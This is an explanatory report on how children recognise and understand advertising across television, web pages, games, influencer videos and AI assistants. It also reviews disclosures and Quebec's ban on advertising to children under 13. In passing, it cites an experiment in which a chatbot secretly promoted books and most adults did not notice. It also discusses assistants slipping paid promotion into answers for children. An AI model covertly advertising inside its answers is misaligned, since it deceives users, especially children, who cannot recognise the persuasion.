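Open questions give the lowest scores. Ward and Wackman (1973) asked children aged 5 to 12 questions such as "What is a commercial?" and graded their understanding as low if they said that commercials entertain, medium if they said that commercials inform, and high if they said that commercials sell. *The development of children's understanding of advertisements on television and the Internet* (Ali, 2008) reports that two-thirds of the 5- to 8-year-olds gave a low-level answer when asked what an advertisement is,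 and fewer than a tenth of the 9- to 12-year-olds gave a high-level one. These results do not necessarily contradict the 90% in Perth, because the question did not prompt children to mention selling. A ten-year-old who says that a commercial is a short film about a toy has answered it correctly.

Oates, Blades and Gunter (2002) showed children aged 6, 8 and 10 a cartoon interrupted by unfamiliar advertisements for sweets, bubble gum and a fruit drink, and asked them the next day what the advertisements were for. Only a quarter of the 8-year-olds and a third of the 10-year-olds said that the advertisements were there to persuade. Older studies, including Robertson and Rossiter's interviews (1974), put this understanding at about age 7 or 8. Robertson and Rossiter also set a much higher standard for full awareness, which required a child to tell advertisements from programmes, know who is behind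 the advertisements and whom they are aimed at, understand their symbolic nature, and be able to criticise the products shown.

Multiple-choice questions are easier because the right answer is on the page, and some children will tick it by luck. Suppose that a share *k* of the children know the answer and the rest guess, with a probability *g* of guessing correctly. The share who get it right, *p*, will be *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*, which means that

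k = (p − g) / (1 − g)

Chan and McNeal (2006) gave 1,800 Chinese children a questionnaire on which, by Ali's calculation, a guess had a 20% to 40% chance of being right. If half the children answer a question correctly, about 38% of all the children know the answer when the chance of guessing it is 20%, but only 17% do when the chance is 40%. Children in this study didn't get more than half right on every question until after age 8.

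Questions can also contain the idea they are meant to test. *Disclosing Influencer Marketing on YouTube to Children* measured understanding of persuasive intent with questions such as "Was the video made to make people like (Brand) fish sticks?" A child who had never thought about why someone made the video could still agree. Such questions are useful for comparing groups of children, but less useful for finding the age at which children work out the purpose themselves.

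### Whether preschoolers know more than they can say

Low scores on open questions might mean only that small children lack the words to answer. Donohue, Henke and Donohue (1980) therefore showed children a cereal commercial and had them point to one of two pictures to show what the commercial's character wanted them to do. One showed a mother and child buying cereal in a supermarket, and the other showed a child watching television. About three-quarters of the children under 6 and nearly all the 6-year-olds chose the supermarket. The researchers concluded that very young children understand what commercials are for.

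Carole Macklin got a similar result in 1985 with the same two kinds of picture, but not when she offered four. In 1987 she tried ten pictures, and then let preschoolers walk to one of three play areas, including a pretend shop. Ballard-Campbell (1983), Bijmolt, Claassen and Brus (1998), and Owen, Auty, Lewis and Berridge (2007) used their own sets of pictures. The table gives some of the results as Ali reports them.

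| Study | Age | Choices | Chose a "correct" answer | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donohue and colleagues | 2–5 | 2 pictures | about 75% | 50% |
| Macklin, 1985 | preschool | 4 pictures | 12% | 25% |
| Macklin, 1987 | 5 | 3 play areas | 40% | 33% |
| Ballard-Campbell | 4 | 3 photographs | 10% | 33% |
| Ballard-Campbell | 6 | 3 photographs | 33% | 33% |
| Ballard-Campbell | 8 | 3 photographs | 80% | 33% |
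| Bijmolt and colleagues | 5–8 | 3 pictures, 2 counted as correct | 69% | 67% |
| Owen and colleagues | 7 | 4 pictures, as many as they liked | 60% | about 50% |

Only Donohue's children and Ballard-Campbell's 8-year-olds clearly did better than guessing. Donohue's result has another possible explanation, because only the supermarket picture, of the two, included the cereal. A three-year-old who has just seen a cereal packet on television may choose that picture because it shows the packet.

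Ballard-Campbell removed that clue by putting the advertised toys in all three photographs. His 4-year-olds then scored far below chance, so they weren't guessing. Most of them must have preferred one of the incorrect photographs, perhaps the one of a child playing with the toys. A 4-year-old could sensibly think that a toy advertisement is meant to get you to play with the toys.

Owen and colleagues also asked their 7-year-olds to explain advertising in words, and only 19% mentioned its persuasive purpose. They concluded that interviews underestimate children, since 60% had pointed to the right picture, a child shaking a piggy bank to get money for a chocolate bar. But Ali estimates that the children pointed to about two of the four pictures on average, which gives a *g* of about 50%. The formula then gives a *k* of 20%, almost the same as the 19% from the interviews. For Ballard-Campbell's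 8-year-olds, the formula lowers 80% to 70%, and about three-quarters of them could explain the purpose aloud. The correction is crude, because children don't choose at random between pictures, but it removes the apparent advantage of pointing in both studies.

None of these experiments had a control group to show whether children simply liked the shop picture best. Ali added one by showing British and Indonesian children aged 4 to 9 either an advertisement or a programme. She then asked them to point to the room in a set of doll's-house models that it was meant to send a doll to: a shop, kitchen, dining room, living room or garden. Across a series of these experiments, she found that children didn't understand advertising's purpose until about 7 or 8, in line with the interviews. In the same year as Donohue's study, Elliot Butter surveyed preschoolers and found that they didn't know that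 commercials are meant to sell, according to the University of Dayton's *Children Fail to Understand TV Commercials, Study Finds* (1980).

Wilcox and colleagues cite studies in which children as young as 3 to 6 tried to persuade other people, so preschoolers have some practical grasp of persuasion. Understanding the seller's perspective appears to be harder. Preschoolers in a role-playing experiment with *Sesame Street* characters understood buying well before selling, and 6-year-olds in another study could not describe themselves favourably to get picked for a team. Children who don't yet deliberately present themselves in a favourable light probably won't suspect a toy company of doing so with its products.

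Zarouali, De Pauw and colleagues (2018), in *Considering children's advertising literacy from a methodological point of view*, argue that both interviews and picture questionnaires have probably overestimated preschoolers' understanding of advertising. They recommend games, such as having one child play the seller from a commercial and another the buyer. Preschoolers may well understand a little more than they say, since small children probably can't put everything they know into words, but the picture tests haven't shown this. Recognising that a doll is advertising when it says it loves Disneyland would also take more understanding than linking cereal with shops.

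### Spotting a commercial

Recognising an advertisement is much easier for children than explaining it, at least on television. Stutts, Vance and Hudleson (1981) showed children a cartoon containing a commercial and had them move a hand to a red square when they thought an advertisement was on. Three-year-olds couldn't do this, but 5- and 7-year-olds could. When Levin, Petros and Petrella (1982) had children say when an advertisement was showing, even 3-year-olds did better than chance, and 5-year-olds were right about 80% of the time.

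Bijmolt and colleagues found that about 90% of the 5- to 8-year-olds they tested could tell advertisements from programmes, but only 8% of the 5- and 6-year-olds could explain the difference. The youngest children often recognise a commercial by features such as its short length or humour.

Older children also struggle when the signs separating advertisements from programmes are less clear. Dale Kunkel (1988) showed children a Flintstones or Smurfs cartoon with a commercial for either a Flintstones cereal or a Smurfs cereal in the break. Both the 4- to 5-year-olds and the 7- to 8-year-olds found it harder to tell the advertisement from the programme when the same characters appeared in both. Google Home's announcement of the film *Beauty and the Beast* posed a similar difficulty because it used the Assistant's regular voice.

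### Web pages, games and videos

Television commercials come with voiceovers, jingles, a change of pace and often an announcement that the programme will be back soon. Blades and colleagues describe a study that tested whether children could recognise advertisements without these cues. Researchers made up web pages for children, some with advertisements among the other pictures, then printed them and asked children to point to the advertisements. Adults found all 27 advertisements and never pointed to anything else. Six-year-olds found just over a quarter, 8-year-olds about half and 10-year-olds about three-quarters. British and Indonesian children did about equally well, although the Indonesian children had used the web less.

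A later version of the study, in China, showed the pages on a screen. The 7-year-olds found about half the advertisements, and by age 9 children found most of them. The researchers also asked participants to explain their choices. Adults mentioned the wording, the persuasive tone or the way the picture stood out from the page. The youngest children mostly said that they had guessed, liked the picture or seen it before, which was impossible because the advertisements were invented. Liking the picture or having seen it before also made up nearly half the reasons that the 9- and 11-year-olds gave. So a child can know what advertisements are for and still not notice one. With television, the order is reversed, and children recognise advertisements before they understand their purpose.

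Many children also fail to recognise advergames as advertising. An (2019) showed 556 South Korean children aged 7 to 11 three images from a game built around a coffee chain, and Packer and colleagues report that 48.5% recognised it as advertising. In an Australian experiment with 156 children aged 7 to 12, about 60% of those who played an advergame for sweets were aware of advertising, compared with 31% of those who saw a banner and 80% of those who watched a video advertisement in return for a reward. The video may have been easier to notice because it stopped the game.

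Children seem to find advertising harder to recognise when they are absorbed in a game. Waiguny and colleagues (2014) found that Austrian children who became more immersed in a game promoting a breakfast cereal were less likely to identify its commercial content. In Britain, Owen and colleagues (2013) tested how well children aged 6 to 10 understood other disguised formats, including Dr Pepper in a *Spider-Man* film and Red Bull in a PlayStation game. Both the younger and the older children understood television commercials better than any of these formats.

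The usual link between age and recognising advertising looks weakest on social media. In a Dutch study, 406 teenagers watched a YouTube video sponsored by Fanta. Among those who saw no disclosure, the 12- to 14-year-olds recognised the sponsored content as advertising more often than the 15- and 16-year-olds. This is only one study, and the younger group may have known the YouTuber better. In the research Packer and colleagues reviewed, eight studies found that understanding rises with age, four found no significant difference and this one found that it falls.

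Interviews in Kazakhstan suggest that enjoyment can distract children from an advertisement's purpose. Every child aged 7 to 10 in *Digital food advertising exposure and perceptions among school-age children* described food advertisements on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram as entertaining. A few said that "they want us to buy things", but most showed no understanding of the commercial purpose. In Perth, most children understood by age 7 or 8 that advertisements are meant to sell. The Kazakh interviewers also asked what the children liked and disliked, so the advertising format may not be the only reason for the difference.

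Exposure alone doesn't seem to teach children much about advertising. Wilcox and colleagues note that children who watch a lot of television are no better at recognising persuasive intent than others their age, and the Indonesian children's lack of web experience made little difference. Children therefore probably won't learn to recognise an assistant's advertising just by growing up with assistants.

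### From a commercial to an assistant's answer

The table summarises the ages and how far to trust them.

| Ability | Typical age | Format | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling an advertisement from a programme | About 5, some children from 3 | Television | Strong, but mostly old and American |
| Pointing out an advertisement on a page | About half of the ads at 8, three-quarters at 10 | Web pages | Moderate: three countries, one research group |
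| Recognising a branded game | About half of children between 7 and 12 | Advergames | Moderate: results vary with the task |
| Recognising a sponsored video | No settled age | Influencer videos | Weak |
| Understanding selling intent | Most by 7–8, 90% by 11–12 | Television | Strong |
| Understanding persuasive intent | Still a minority at 11–12 | Television | Strong that it comes late, weak on the exact age |
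| Recognising promotion inside an answer | Unknown | AI assistants | Too few experiments to give an age |

Labelled advertisements under ChatGPT answers are similar to those on the invented web pages, so a reasonable first guess from those results is that 8-year-olds would miss many of them. Praise for a product inside an answer has no box around it, and a smart speaker says everything in the same voice. An 8-year-old who overlooks half the advertisements that every adult can see is unlikely to do better with a sentence praising a construction set. This is an inference from web pages to assistants, but all the differences that come to mind make advertising harder to recognise in an assistant.

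The experiments also made it easier for children to recognise advertising. Researchers told them to look for advertisements, or asked about advertising straight after showing them some. A child who asks a speaker for a birthday idea gets no such prompt, so the figures from Perth and the Netherlands are weak evidence of whether the child would think of advertising at all.

An on-screen advertising label helps only children who read well enough to use it, but speech also reaches children who can't read. Even recognising an advertisement would be of limited use to a four-year-old with a talking doll, because most children of that age can't say what an advertisement is for.

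Adults are a useful benchmark for children's recognition of advertising on web pages, but not in a chatbot's answers. Adults found every advertisement on the invented pages, so it made sense to ask at what age children do as well. However, only 22% of adults noticed any bias in the chatbot that was secretly selling books, so a twelve-year-old who matched them would still usually miss the promotion. A study of the age at which children recognise such promotion would also need a control group that hears an unsponsored answer, because otherwise a child who has learned to call everything an advertisement would get a perfect score.

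## Whether labels and warnings protect children, and what a friendly speaker changes

A child who recognises an advertisement and knows what it is for may still want the product. Packer and colleagues reviewed 38 articles to find out whether understanding advertising protects young people from it. Nine of the studies measured attitudes in ways similar enough to combine. In these, young people who had seen advertising for unhealthy products liked the brand or product more than those who hadn't, by about 0.4 standard deviations, so the average young person who had seen the advertising liked the product more than about 65% of those who hadn't. The effect varied widely between studies, but advertising influenced both teenagers and children up to 12, and digital formats worked about as well as older ones.

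Seven studies also tested whether young people who understood advertising better were less influenced by it. Five found they were not. In one of the other two, understanding advertising helped only children who already knew the advertised snack was unhealthy, so knowing about the product may help children use what they know about advertising.

Packer and colleagues conclude that understanding advertising doesn't protect young people, and that reducing their exposure to it is likely to work better than labels or lessons. The evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion suggests. One of the five studies was the Belgian experiment with the Wii commercial, in which too few children understood persuasive intent to show whether such understanding protects anyone. Six of the seven studies also had some risk of bias. Packer and colleagues left out experiments on disclosures and on teaching children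 about advertising, so they did not test the remedies they rank below reduced exposure. They also could not combine the results on how age changes the effects, because too few studies were suitable.

### Thinking of it in time

In *Strengthening Children's Advertising Defenses*, Rozendaal, Buijs and van Reijmersdal (2016) use a theory that Rozendaal and other colleagues published in 2011 to explain why children may not use their persuasion knowledge while an advertisement is amusing them. To resist a funny commercial, a child has to turn their attention away from the fun, remember what advertisements are for and apply this to the one on the screen. That takes working memory and self-control, which are still developing, so children under 12 often need a cue to do it. Distrust takes less effort, because a child can feel that a commercial isn't honest without working out what the advertiser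 wants. If the theory is right, a warning that makes children suspicious should work better than one that explains what advertising is for.

Rozendaal and colleagues tested this with 159 Dutch children aged 8 to 10, who watched part of a children's series followed by three commercials, including one for Nutella. Just before the commercials, most of the children heard and read a warning from Olec, a cartoon monster that the channel uses to separate programmes from advertising. Some warnings explained commercial intent, meaning that commercials are meant to make children like and buy products. Others explained manipulative intent, with the words "commercials are not always fair, sometimes they tell things that are untrue". Half of the children who got a warning also saw a small picture of Olec with a red flag for three seconds during each commercial. The table shows average answers on a scale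 from 1 to 4.

| | No warning | Commercial intent | Commercial intent and flag | Manipulative intent | Manipulative intent and flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted Nutella | 3.07 | 2.76 | 2.89 | 2.60 | 2.68 |
| Understood selling intent | 3.27 | 3.24 | 3.60 | 3.66 | 3.10 |
| Understood persuasive intent | 2.67 | 3.25 | 2.98 | 3.07 | 2.69 |
| Distrusted the commercial | 2.17 | 2.06 | 2.46 | 2.76 | 2.85 |

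Only distrust differed significantly between the groups, and only the warning about manipulative intent raised it. The flag made no difference. Explaining commercial intent may have had little effect because most of the children already knew that the commercial was meant to sell Nutella. Rozendaal and colleagues note that such explanations do help adults resist advertising, although a label and warning made little difference to the adults in Salvi and colleagues' chatbot experiment.

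The researchers then estimated how much of the manipulative-intent warning's effect on desire came from distrust:

total effect = direct effect + (effect on distrust × link between distrust and desire)

−0.46 ≈ −0.23 + (0.91 × −0.26)

The figures are in standard deviations, so about half of the fall in desire seems to have come through distrust. But the researchers assigned only the warnings at random, so the −0.26 is a correlation. A child who dislikes Nutella may also be more likely to distrust its commercial. The distrust questions also closely resembled the warning. One asked whether the commercial said untrue things, minutes after Olec had said that commercials sometimes do, so some children may have been repeating what he said.

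Taken alone, the total effect of −0.46 would be statistically significant, but the comparison of all five groups was not, and Rozendaal and colleagues rejected their prediction that warnings would reduce desire. With about 30 children in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more between two groups. In Packer and colleagues' review, the effect of seeing an advertisement was about 0.4, so the experiment could easily have missed a warning that completely cancelled the effect of a typical advertisement. Detecting such a warning would take about 100 children in each group.

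The warning that worked best would also be a poor fit for the kitchen speaker. It alerts children to untruths, but a child who listened for lies in the speaker's praise of the Tumblecraft Castle might find none and trust the answer more.

### When the child likes the person advertising

Sophie Boerman and Eva van Reijmersdal tested a written disclosure in *Disclosing Influencer Marketing on YouTube to Children* (2020). They showed 112 Dutch children aged 8 to 12 a short video in which Enzo Knol, a YouTuber with more than two million followers, cooks fish fingers and repeatedly calls them healthy. For about half of the children, the video began with a statement that the brand was paying him to advertise, shown for ten seconds as white text on a black screen and not read aloud.

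Most of these children remembered seeing some text, but only 48% could say what it was about. Those who could were much better at recognising the advertising, scoring 5.13 out of 6 compared with 3.55 for children who had not seen the text. They also understood selling intent and persuasive intent better. They may have been more attentive to begin with, but the researchers found the same pattern, though weaker, when comparing everyone who had seen the text with everyone who hadn't.

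The disclosure had no significant overall effect on how much the children liked the brand or wanted fish fingers for dinner, but it did help them remember the brand. Among those who recalled the disclosure, 93% could name the brand, compared with 56% of those who saw no disclosure.

Boerman and van Reijmersdal nevertheless conclude that disclosures can make children more resistant, because children who understood selling intent better wanted the fish fingers less. Their estimates for children who remembered the disclosure, in points on the six-point scale, add up as follows:

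| Route from the disclosure to wanting fish fingers | Effect |
|---|---|
| Through understanding selling intent | −0.70 |
| Through understanding persuasive intent | +0.51 |
| Through advertising recognition | +0.07 |
| Direct effect | −0.15 |
| Total | −0.27 |

Only the −0.70 was statistically significant. Understanding persuasive intent appeared to have the opposite effect, which makes little psychological sense. The two kinds of understanding are probably correlated, and with so few children, an analysis that separates them can easily show opposite effects. The total is more reliable, but it could be due to chance.

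The researchers also asked about the children's bond with Knol, for instance whether they wanted to be like him or would be sorry if he stopped making videos. The disclosure helped children with a weak bond understand that the video was meant to sell, which lowered their opinion of the brand by 0.99 points. The drop was 0.63 points for children with a moderate bond and 0.06 for those with a strong one. Children who were attached to Knol could understand that the video was there to sell fish fingers without thinking less of the brand. However, the bond did not significantly change the disclosure's effect on how much children wanted the product. Most of the children also rarely or never watched Knol's videos, so the experiment included few devoted fans.

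MediaSmarts' *Children and advertising* describes a similar reaction. Children who realised that YouTubers were probably earning money from a product still thought the recommendation was sincere. They could be right, since people do sometimes take money to recommend things they like. A child can therefore understand a disclosure fully and still see no reason to change their mind.

The evidence is clearer for older teenagers because the groups tested were much larger. In *Effects of social media sponsorship disclosure on adolescents' advertising literacy*, Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed 3,149 Taiwanese students aged 15 to 18 a social media post about sharing alcohol-free Heineken at a birthday party. One version opened by stating that Heineken had sponsored the post and ended with hashtags such as "#Ad". Another had only the hashtags, and a third had no disclosure. The students recognised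 the full version as advertising 80% of the time, the hashtag version 69% and the unmarked version 65%.

The students' intention to buy the beer was nearly identical in all three groups, at 1.99, 2.00 and 1.96 on a four-point scale. Each group had more than 1,000 students, which is enough to rule out the full disclosure having lowered intention by more than about 0.03 points. But most students had little interest in the beer to begin with, so there was less room for a disclosure to reduce it. They were also reporting an intention on a questionnaire, with a teacher in the room, rather than buying anything.

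Disclosures therefore seem better at helping young people recognise advertising than at protecting them from it, and even the effect on recognition isn't reliable. In *A Path Toward a More Understandable Advertising Disclosure for Children*, Spielvogel describes the findings on children's awareness of persuasion as mixed and says researchers don't agree on what makes a disclosure effective.

### How far children trust a machine that talks

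Unlike a YouTuber, an AI assistant replies to the individual child. Several studies have examined what children think of assistants, but not whether they notice advertising from them. In 2022, Andries and Robertson gave a questionnaire to 166 children aged 8 to 11 at two Scottish schools and interviewed 28 children, some as young as 6 (*Alexa doesn't have that many feelings*, 2023). Nearly all the children who completed the questionnaire had a smart speaker at home.

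Of these children, 79% agreed that Alexa was smart, and 35% thought it always gave correct information. Most trusted their speaker less than they trusted a friend. Among the eight-year-olds, however, 49% trusted it as much as a friend and another 13% trusted it more. Seven-year-olds might be even more trusting, but none answered the questionnaire.

When children in the interviews said they trusted their speaker, some meant that it would keep a secret. "Friends have mouths – Alexa does not," one girl explained. A child can trust a speaker in this way and still doubt its advice about presents.

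A few children had noticed that a company was involved. One thought the speaker listened and reported to the company it worked for. An older boy said there was no point in telling it you were sad, because "Alexa will just give you adverts for like, anti-crying material or something". He expected a speaker to advertise, but he said this in a conversation about secrets, so it doesn't show that he would recognise an advertisement inside an answer to an unrelated question.

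Children also test talking machines. Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *If My Toy Could Talk*, had 76 American children aged 7 to 9 design chatbot versions of their own toys. About 61% of the children's messages tested the toy. For example, they asked its name again later to see if it remembered, or gave it sums to do. Nineteen children fed it false information, such as the wrong day for a meal in *The Very Hungry Caterpillar*, which they had read in class. When the toy got the story wrong, one child replied, "you're lying", and demanded the truth.

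These children listened actively, but they had help. Their lessons encouraged them to look for mistakes, and teachers could set the software to make errors on purpose. More importantly, the children could check the toy's answers against something they already knew, such as a name they had chosen or a book they had just read. A child who asks a speaker what to give a friend has no right answer to check the suggestion against.

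The children's questions also fell into five groups: the toy's identity, knowledge, abilities, memory and feelings towards the child. None of these concerned who had made the toy or what its maker might gain from its answers. Each child had designed the character, so they had no reason to suspect a sponsor. A child with a shop-bought toy would have more reason to ask, but might not think of it.

Friendliness could make advertising harder to resist. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, a study of students and a robot that gave a wrong answer in maths, cites research showing that likeable social behaviour can make robots more persuasive. *The robotic mentalist*, the closest experiment to robot advertising, tested whether people would find a robot less credible if the company behind it had a manipulative aim. It found no significant drop in credibility, and how much people thought they knew about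 persuasion made no significant difference either. The experiment did not study children.

Searches of the research literature found no experiment in which a robot, voice assistant or chatbot advertised to children, so nobody seems to have measured how often children notice such advertising, whether it changes what they want, or whether a warning helps. Boerman and van Reijmersdal's results suggest that a child who is fond of a speaker might forgive its advertising, but a bond with a machine may differ from a bond with a person. Knol has a reputation to lose, for example, and a child may not think a machine can sell out.

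### A spoken disclosure for a seven-year-old

If the kitchen speaker had to disclose the sponsorship before answering the birthday question, a voice different from the assistant's might say, "This is an advert. The people who make Tumblecraft are paying us to talk about their castle, so that you'll want it. Your friend might like another toy more."

This wording avoids "sponsored" because a seven-year-old may not know the word, and "partner" would be worse because it sounds like a friend. Its second sentence explains the payment and what it is for. In the Dutch study of the Fanta video, even the 12- to 14-year-olds used what they knew about advertising only when a disclosure explained its purpose, whereas the 15- and 16-year-olds needed only to be told that the video contained advertising. The last sentence gives the child a reason for doubt without claiming that the advertisement is false.

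| What the disclosure has to do | Closest test with children | Not yet tested |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a child who can't read well | Speech and text together, ages 8–10, television | Speech alone |
| Come at the right moment | Just before a commercial break | Just before or during an assistant's answer |
| Stand out from the advertisement | A cartoon character familiar from commercial breaks | A second voice on a speaker |
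| Explain who is paying | Written text, ages 8–12, YouTube | The same explanation spoken to a seven-year-old |
| Give a reason for doubt | A warning that commercials can be unfair and untrue | A milder warning about a truthful answer |
| Work on a child who likes the speaker | A YouTuber, where a strong bond removed the effect on brand attitude | An assistant or a talking toy |

The second voice makes the disclosure clearer, and it also matters because a child who heard the assistant itself announce the payment might admire its honesty and trust it more. Lin and colleagues cite studies in which disclosures made people more willing to buy because the advertiser seemed open and authentic. The assistant would have to reserve the second voice for disclosures so that children could learn what it means.

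A disclosure could also make unmarked promotion more convincing. Once children learn that a special voice introduces advertisements, they may assume everything else the assistant says is impartial. They would be wrong if the company labelled only some paid mentions, or if the assistant favoured the company's own products without anyone paying for the mention.

Warnings are harder to time in a conversation than on television. A broadcaster knows when the commercials start, but a child can ask six questions about presents in two minutes. Children would soon ignore a warning before every answer, and the effect of a single warning at the start would probably wear off. Rozendaal and colleagues questioned the children immediately after the commercials, so their experiment doesn't show how long a warning's effect lasts. The speaker's offer to add the castle to the shopping list makes this worse,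 because it prompts the child to decide straight away. Leaving out the offer, or sending it to a parent's phone, might help a seven-year-old more than better wording.

To test all this, researchers could invent two equally good construction sets and pick one at random for the speaker to promote. One group of children would hear the promotion with a disclosure, a second would hear it without one, and a third would hear a neutral answer. Each child would then choose a set and say why the speaker had talked about it. If 60% chose the promoted set without a disclosure, the researchers would need about 170 children in each group to reliably detect a fall to 45% with one. They would also have to repeat the test some weeks later, after the children had grown used to the speaker and perhaps fond of it.

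## Quebec's ban on advertising to children under 13

Since 1980, the Canadian province of Quebec has prohibited commercial advertising directed at children under 13, even if it is labelled. Unlike labels and warnings, the ban doesn't leave children to resist the advertising themselves. The province's consumer protection agency, the Office de la protection du consommateur, enforces it. The agency's known cases concern products such as muffins, cereal and soft drinks, and none involves an AI system.

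### What the Act prohibits

Section 248 of Quebec's Consumer Protection Act bans advertising to children under 13 in every medium, whether or not the product is bad for them. The Office de la protection du consommateur's *Mémoire présenté à la Commission spéciale sur les impacts des écrans* (2025), a brief to a commission on screens and young people, gives the example of spring water, which companies can't advertise to children even though it isn't a sugary drink.

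The Act defines an advertising message as one intended to promote a good, a service or an organisation in Quebec. The definition doesn't mention payment. In its brief, the Office wrote that an influencer's unsponsored post could be an advertising message if it encourages followers to buy something or promotes a business. No known case has tested the Office's interpretation. An influencer who receives money or free products for a promotion counts as an advertiser.

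For the ban to apply, the message must also have a commercial purpose. A campaign may encourage children to wear bicycle helmets, but not a particular brand of helmet. A company's logo or mascot counts as a commercial message even without words.

To decide whether a message is directed at children, section 249 requires an assessment of its context, and in particular of:

- the nature and intended purpose of the product,
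- the way the message presents it, and
- the time and place at which the message appears.

No single criterion is decisive. Under the section, a company also can't defend an advertisement merely by showing that it appeared in a magazine or programme for adults or for a mixed audience.

The Office de la protection du consommateur's *Publicité destinée aux enfants de moins de 13 ans* (2012), a guide that the agency still offers to businesses, explains how the criteria combine for television. Advertising a toy is illegal if children make up more than 15% of the audience. Advertising a cleaning product is legal if they make up 15% or less, whatever the advertisement's design. In most other cases, legality depends on whether the design would interest children. The 15% threshold is flexible, because 10% of a very popular programme's audience can be a lot of children.

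The guide also describes a fictional dairy that gives children at a day camp a colouring book with discount coupons for strawberry milk. Although the dairy has marked the book "for parents", the Office would consider it illegal because both the milk and the colouring book appeal to children.

Section 252 determines who is liable by defining "to advertise" as preparing, using, distributing, publishing or broadcasting an advertisement, or having someone else distribute, publish or broadcast it. This covers the manufacturer, the advertising agency and the broadcaster. A company director who knew about the offence can also be liable, as can anyone who helped or encouraged the company to commit it.

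The regulations allow three exceptions: advertisements in children's magazines, announcements of children's shows, and messages on packaging or in shop displays. None of these may use superlatives, compare products, or directly urge a child to buy something or ask someone else to buy it. A cereal box can show elves and princesses but can't tell children to ask their mother for the cereal. The exception for shows extends to films, so it might have covered Google Home's announcement of *Beauty and the Beast* if the speaker had made it in Quebec and a regulator had considered it directed at children.

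### Irwin Toy's challenge

In 1980 the toy manufacturer Irwin Toy asked a Quebec court to strike down sections 248 and 249, according to OJEN's *Landmark Case*, a teaching resource on the dispute. The company lost, won in part on appeal, and then lost three to two at the Supreme Court of Canada in *Irwin Toy Ltd. v. Québec (Procureur général)* (1989).

Irwin Toy argued that Quebec was really regulating television, which is a federal matter. The court disagreed, because the law covered advertising to children in all media and its main purpose was to protect consumers. But all five judges agreed with the company that the ban restricted freedom of expression, because an advertisement conveys a meaning and Quebec had set out to keep that meaning from children. *Commercial Expression Comes of Age* (1990) explains that the judgment, together with another case from around that time, established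 that Canada's constitution protects advertising.

Canadian governments may limit this freedom if they can justify the limit. Quebec had to show that its objective was pressing and substantial, that the ban was rationally connected to that objective, that it restricted expression as little as was reasonably necessary, and that the ban's harmful effects were not out of proportion to the objective. The company also objected that section 249 was too vague for anyone to know what was illegal. The majority found it clear enough for courts to apply.

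The evidence on children mattered most to the first and third of these requirements. The Supreme Court of Canada held that Quebec couldn't invent a new purpose for the ban after passing it, but could use the latest research to show that the original purpose was still important. The evidence included a 1981 US Federal Trade Commission staff report, which concluded that very young children don't understand that advertising is meant to persuade them. The majority saw this as a sound basis for treating television advertising to young children as manipulative.

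That report was mainly about children aged six and under, whereas Quebec's ban also protects twelve-year-olds. The majority didn't require Quebec to prove its case separately for every age. It refused to "take a restrictive approach to social science evidence" or to make legislatures choose the least ambitious way of protecting vulnerable groups. If the test is whether children understand persuasive intent, later research supports the age limit better than the 1981 report did, because most of the 11- and 12-year-olds in Perth didn't understand it. If children only need to understand selling intent, an age limit of 13 looks high.

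Justice McIntyre, joined by Justice Beetz, dissented on whether Quebec had justified the ban. He was not persuaded that advertising put children at risk, and he considered a total ban below an arbitrary age disproportionate even if it did. The majority required only that the legislature have a reasonable basis for its conclusion, while McIntyre wanted firmer proof of harm before the state restricted speech. His objection is stronger for a twelve-year-old who understands the purpose of commercials than for a four-year-old who doesn't.

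### Muffins, cereal and a water playground

The best-documented prosecution began in early 2007, when a consumer group, the Union des consommateurs, and the Coalition québécoise sur la problématique du poids (Coalition Poids), which campaigns on weight-related health problems, complained about Saputo. The company was promoting its Igor muffins, named after a cartoon gorilla, in daycare centres. Its promotional material included a music CD, samples and coupons, according to the Institute of Marriage and Family Canada's *Marketing and children*. The number of alleged violations was 36 according to *IGOR and the law* (2007) and up to 30 according to Just Food, but both reported possible fines of $60,000. (These and the other amounts are in Canadian dollars.)

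*Why Lucky Charms wasn't so lucky* (Larose, 2013) reports that Saputo had labelled the daycare bags as intended for parents, much like the dairy in the Office's example. Each bag contained a muffin, stickers and a children's book. Saputo and its advertising agency, P2P, pleaded guilty, and the charges also covered a website for children. The blog Weighty Matters (2009) reports that Saputo admitted 22 charges and agreed to pay $44,000. That is $2,000 per charge, the minimum fine for a company in the Office's 2012 guide.

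Théberge (2022), in *Votre demande d’accès à l’information du 17 août 2022*, reproduces a list of seven cases with guilty pleas, which a member of the public had sent to the Office. The Office found charge documents for every case except Maple Leaf's. The table adds what Larose and Coalition Poids reported about the companies' conduct.

| Date | Company | What it did | Who complained, if known |
|---|---|---|---|
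| 26 January 2009 | Saputo | Promoted Igor muffins in daycare centres and online | Union des consommateurs and Coalition Poids |
| 25 February 2009 | General Mills | Promoted Lucky Charms cereal on a website with games and animated stories | |
| 8 May 2009 | Burger King | Used toys to promote its meals | Coalition Poids |
| 20 July 2009 | McDonald's | Advertised Chicken McNuggets during a television show popular with children | |
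| 19 June 2012 | Maple Leaf Foods | Advertised Top Dogs sausages on a children's channel | Coalition Poids |
| 25 February 2015 | Kellogg's | Promoted Rice Krispies with colouring and craft activities | |
| October 2015 | Coca-Cola | Promoted Fanta in a water play area | Coalition Poids |

Saputo's is the only fine for which these sources give an amount, so they can't show whether other companies also paid the minimum.

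The Maple Leaf complaint shows how an outsider can apply the Act. *Publicité aux enfants* (Coalition Poids, 2012) identifies a commercial broadcast at 4.34 p.m. on 22 July 2010, during the cartoon *Hot Wheels: Battle Force 5*. The commercial called the sausages a treat for children, which addressed the first criterion. It also showed children enthusiastically eating hot dogs and aired during a children's programme. The Coalition had evidence for all three criteria without seeing the company's internal documents.

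Coca-Cola's play area was at La Ronde, an amusement park in Montreal. Coalition Poids (2015) says the equipment was covered with childlike characters drinking Fanta, and that children had to wear a nappy to enter. These details would have made it hard to argue that the advertising was aimed at adults. Coca-Cola had publicly promised not to market directly to children under 12, and the Coalition took the company's guilty plea as proof that such promises can't replace a law.

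These prosecutions were slow. Saputo pleaded guilty almost two years after the complaint, Maple Leaf 21 months after, and Coca-Cola in 2015 after a 2013 complaint. A muffin promotion is probably over by then, and a company could replace the model behind an assistant several times in two years.

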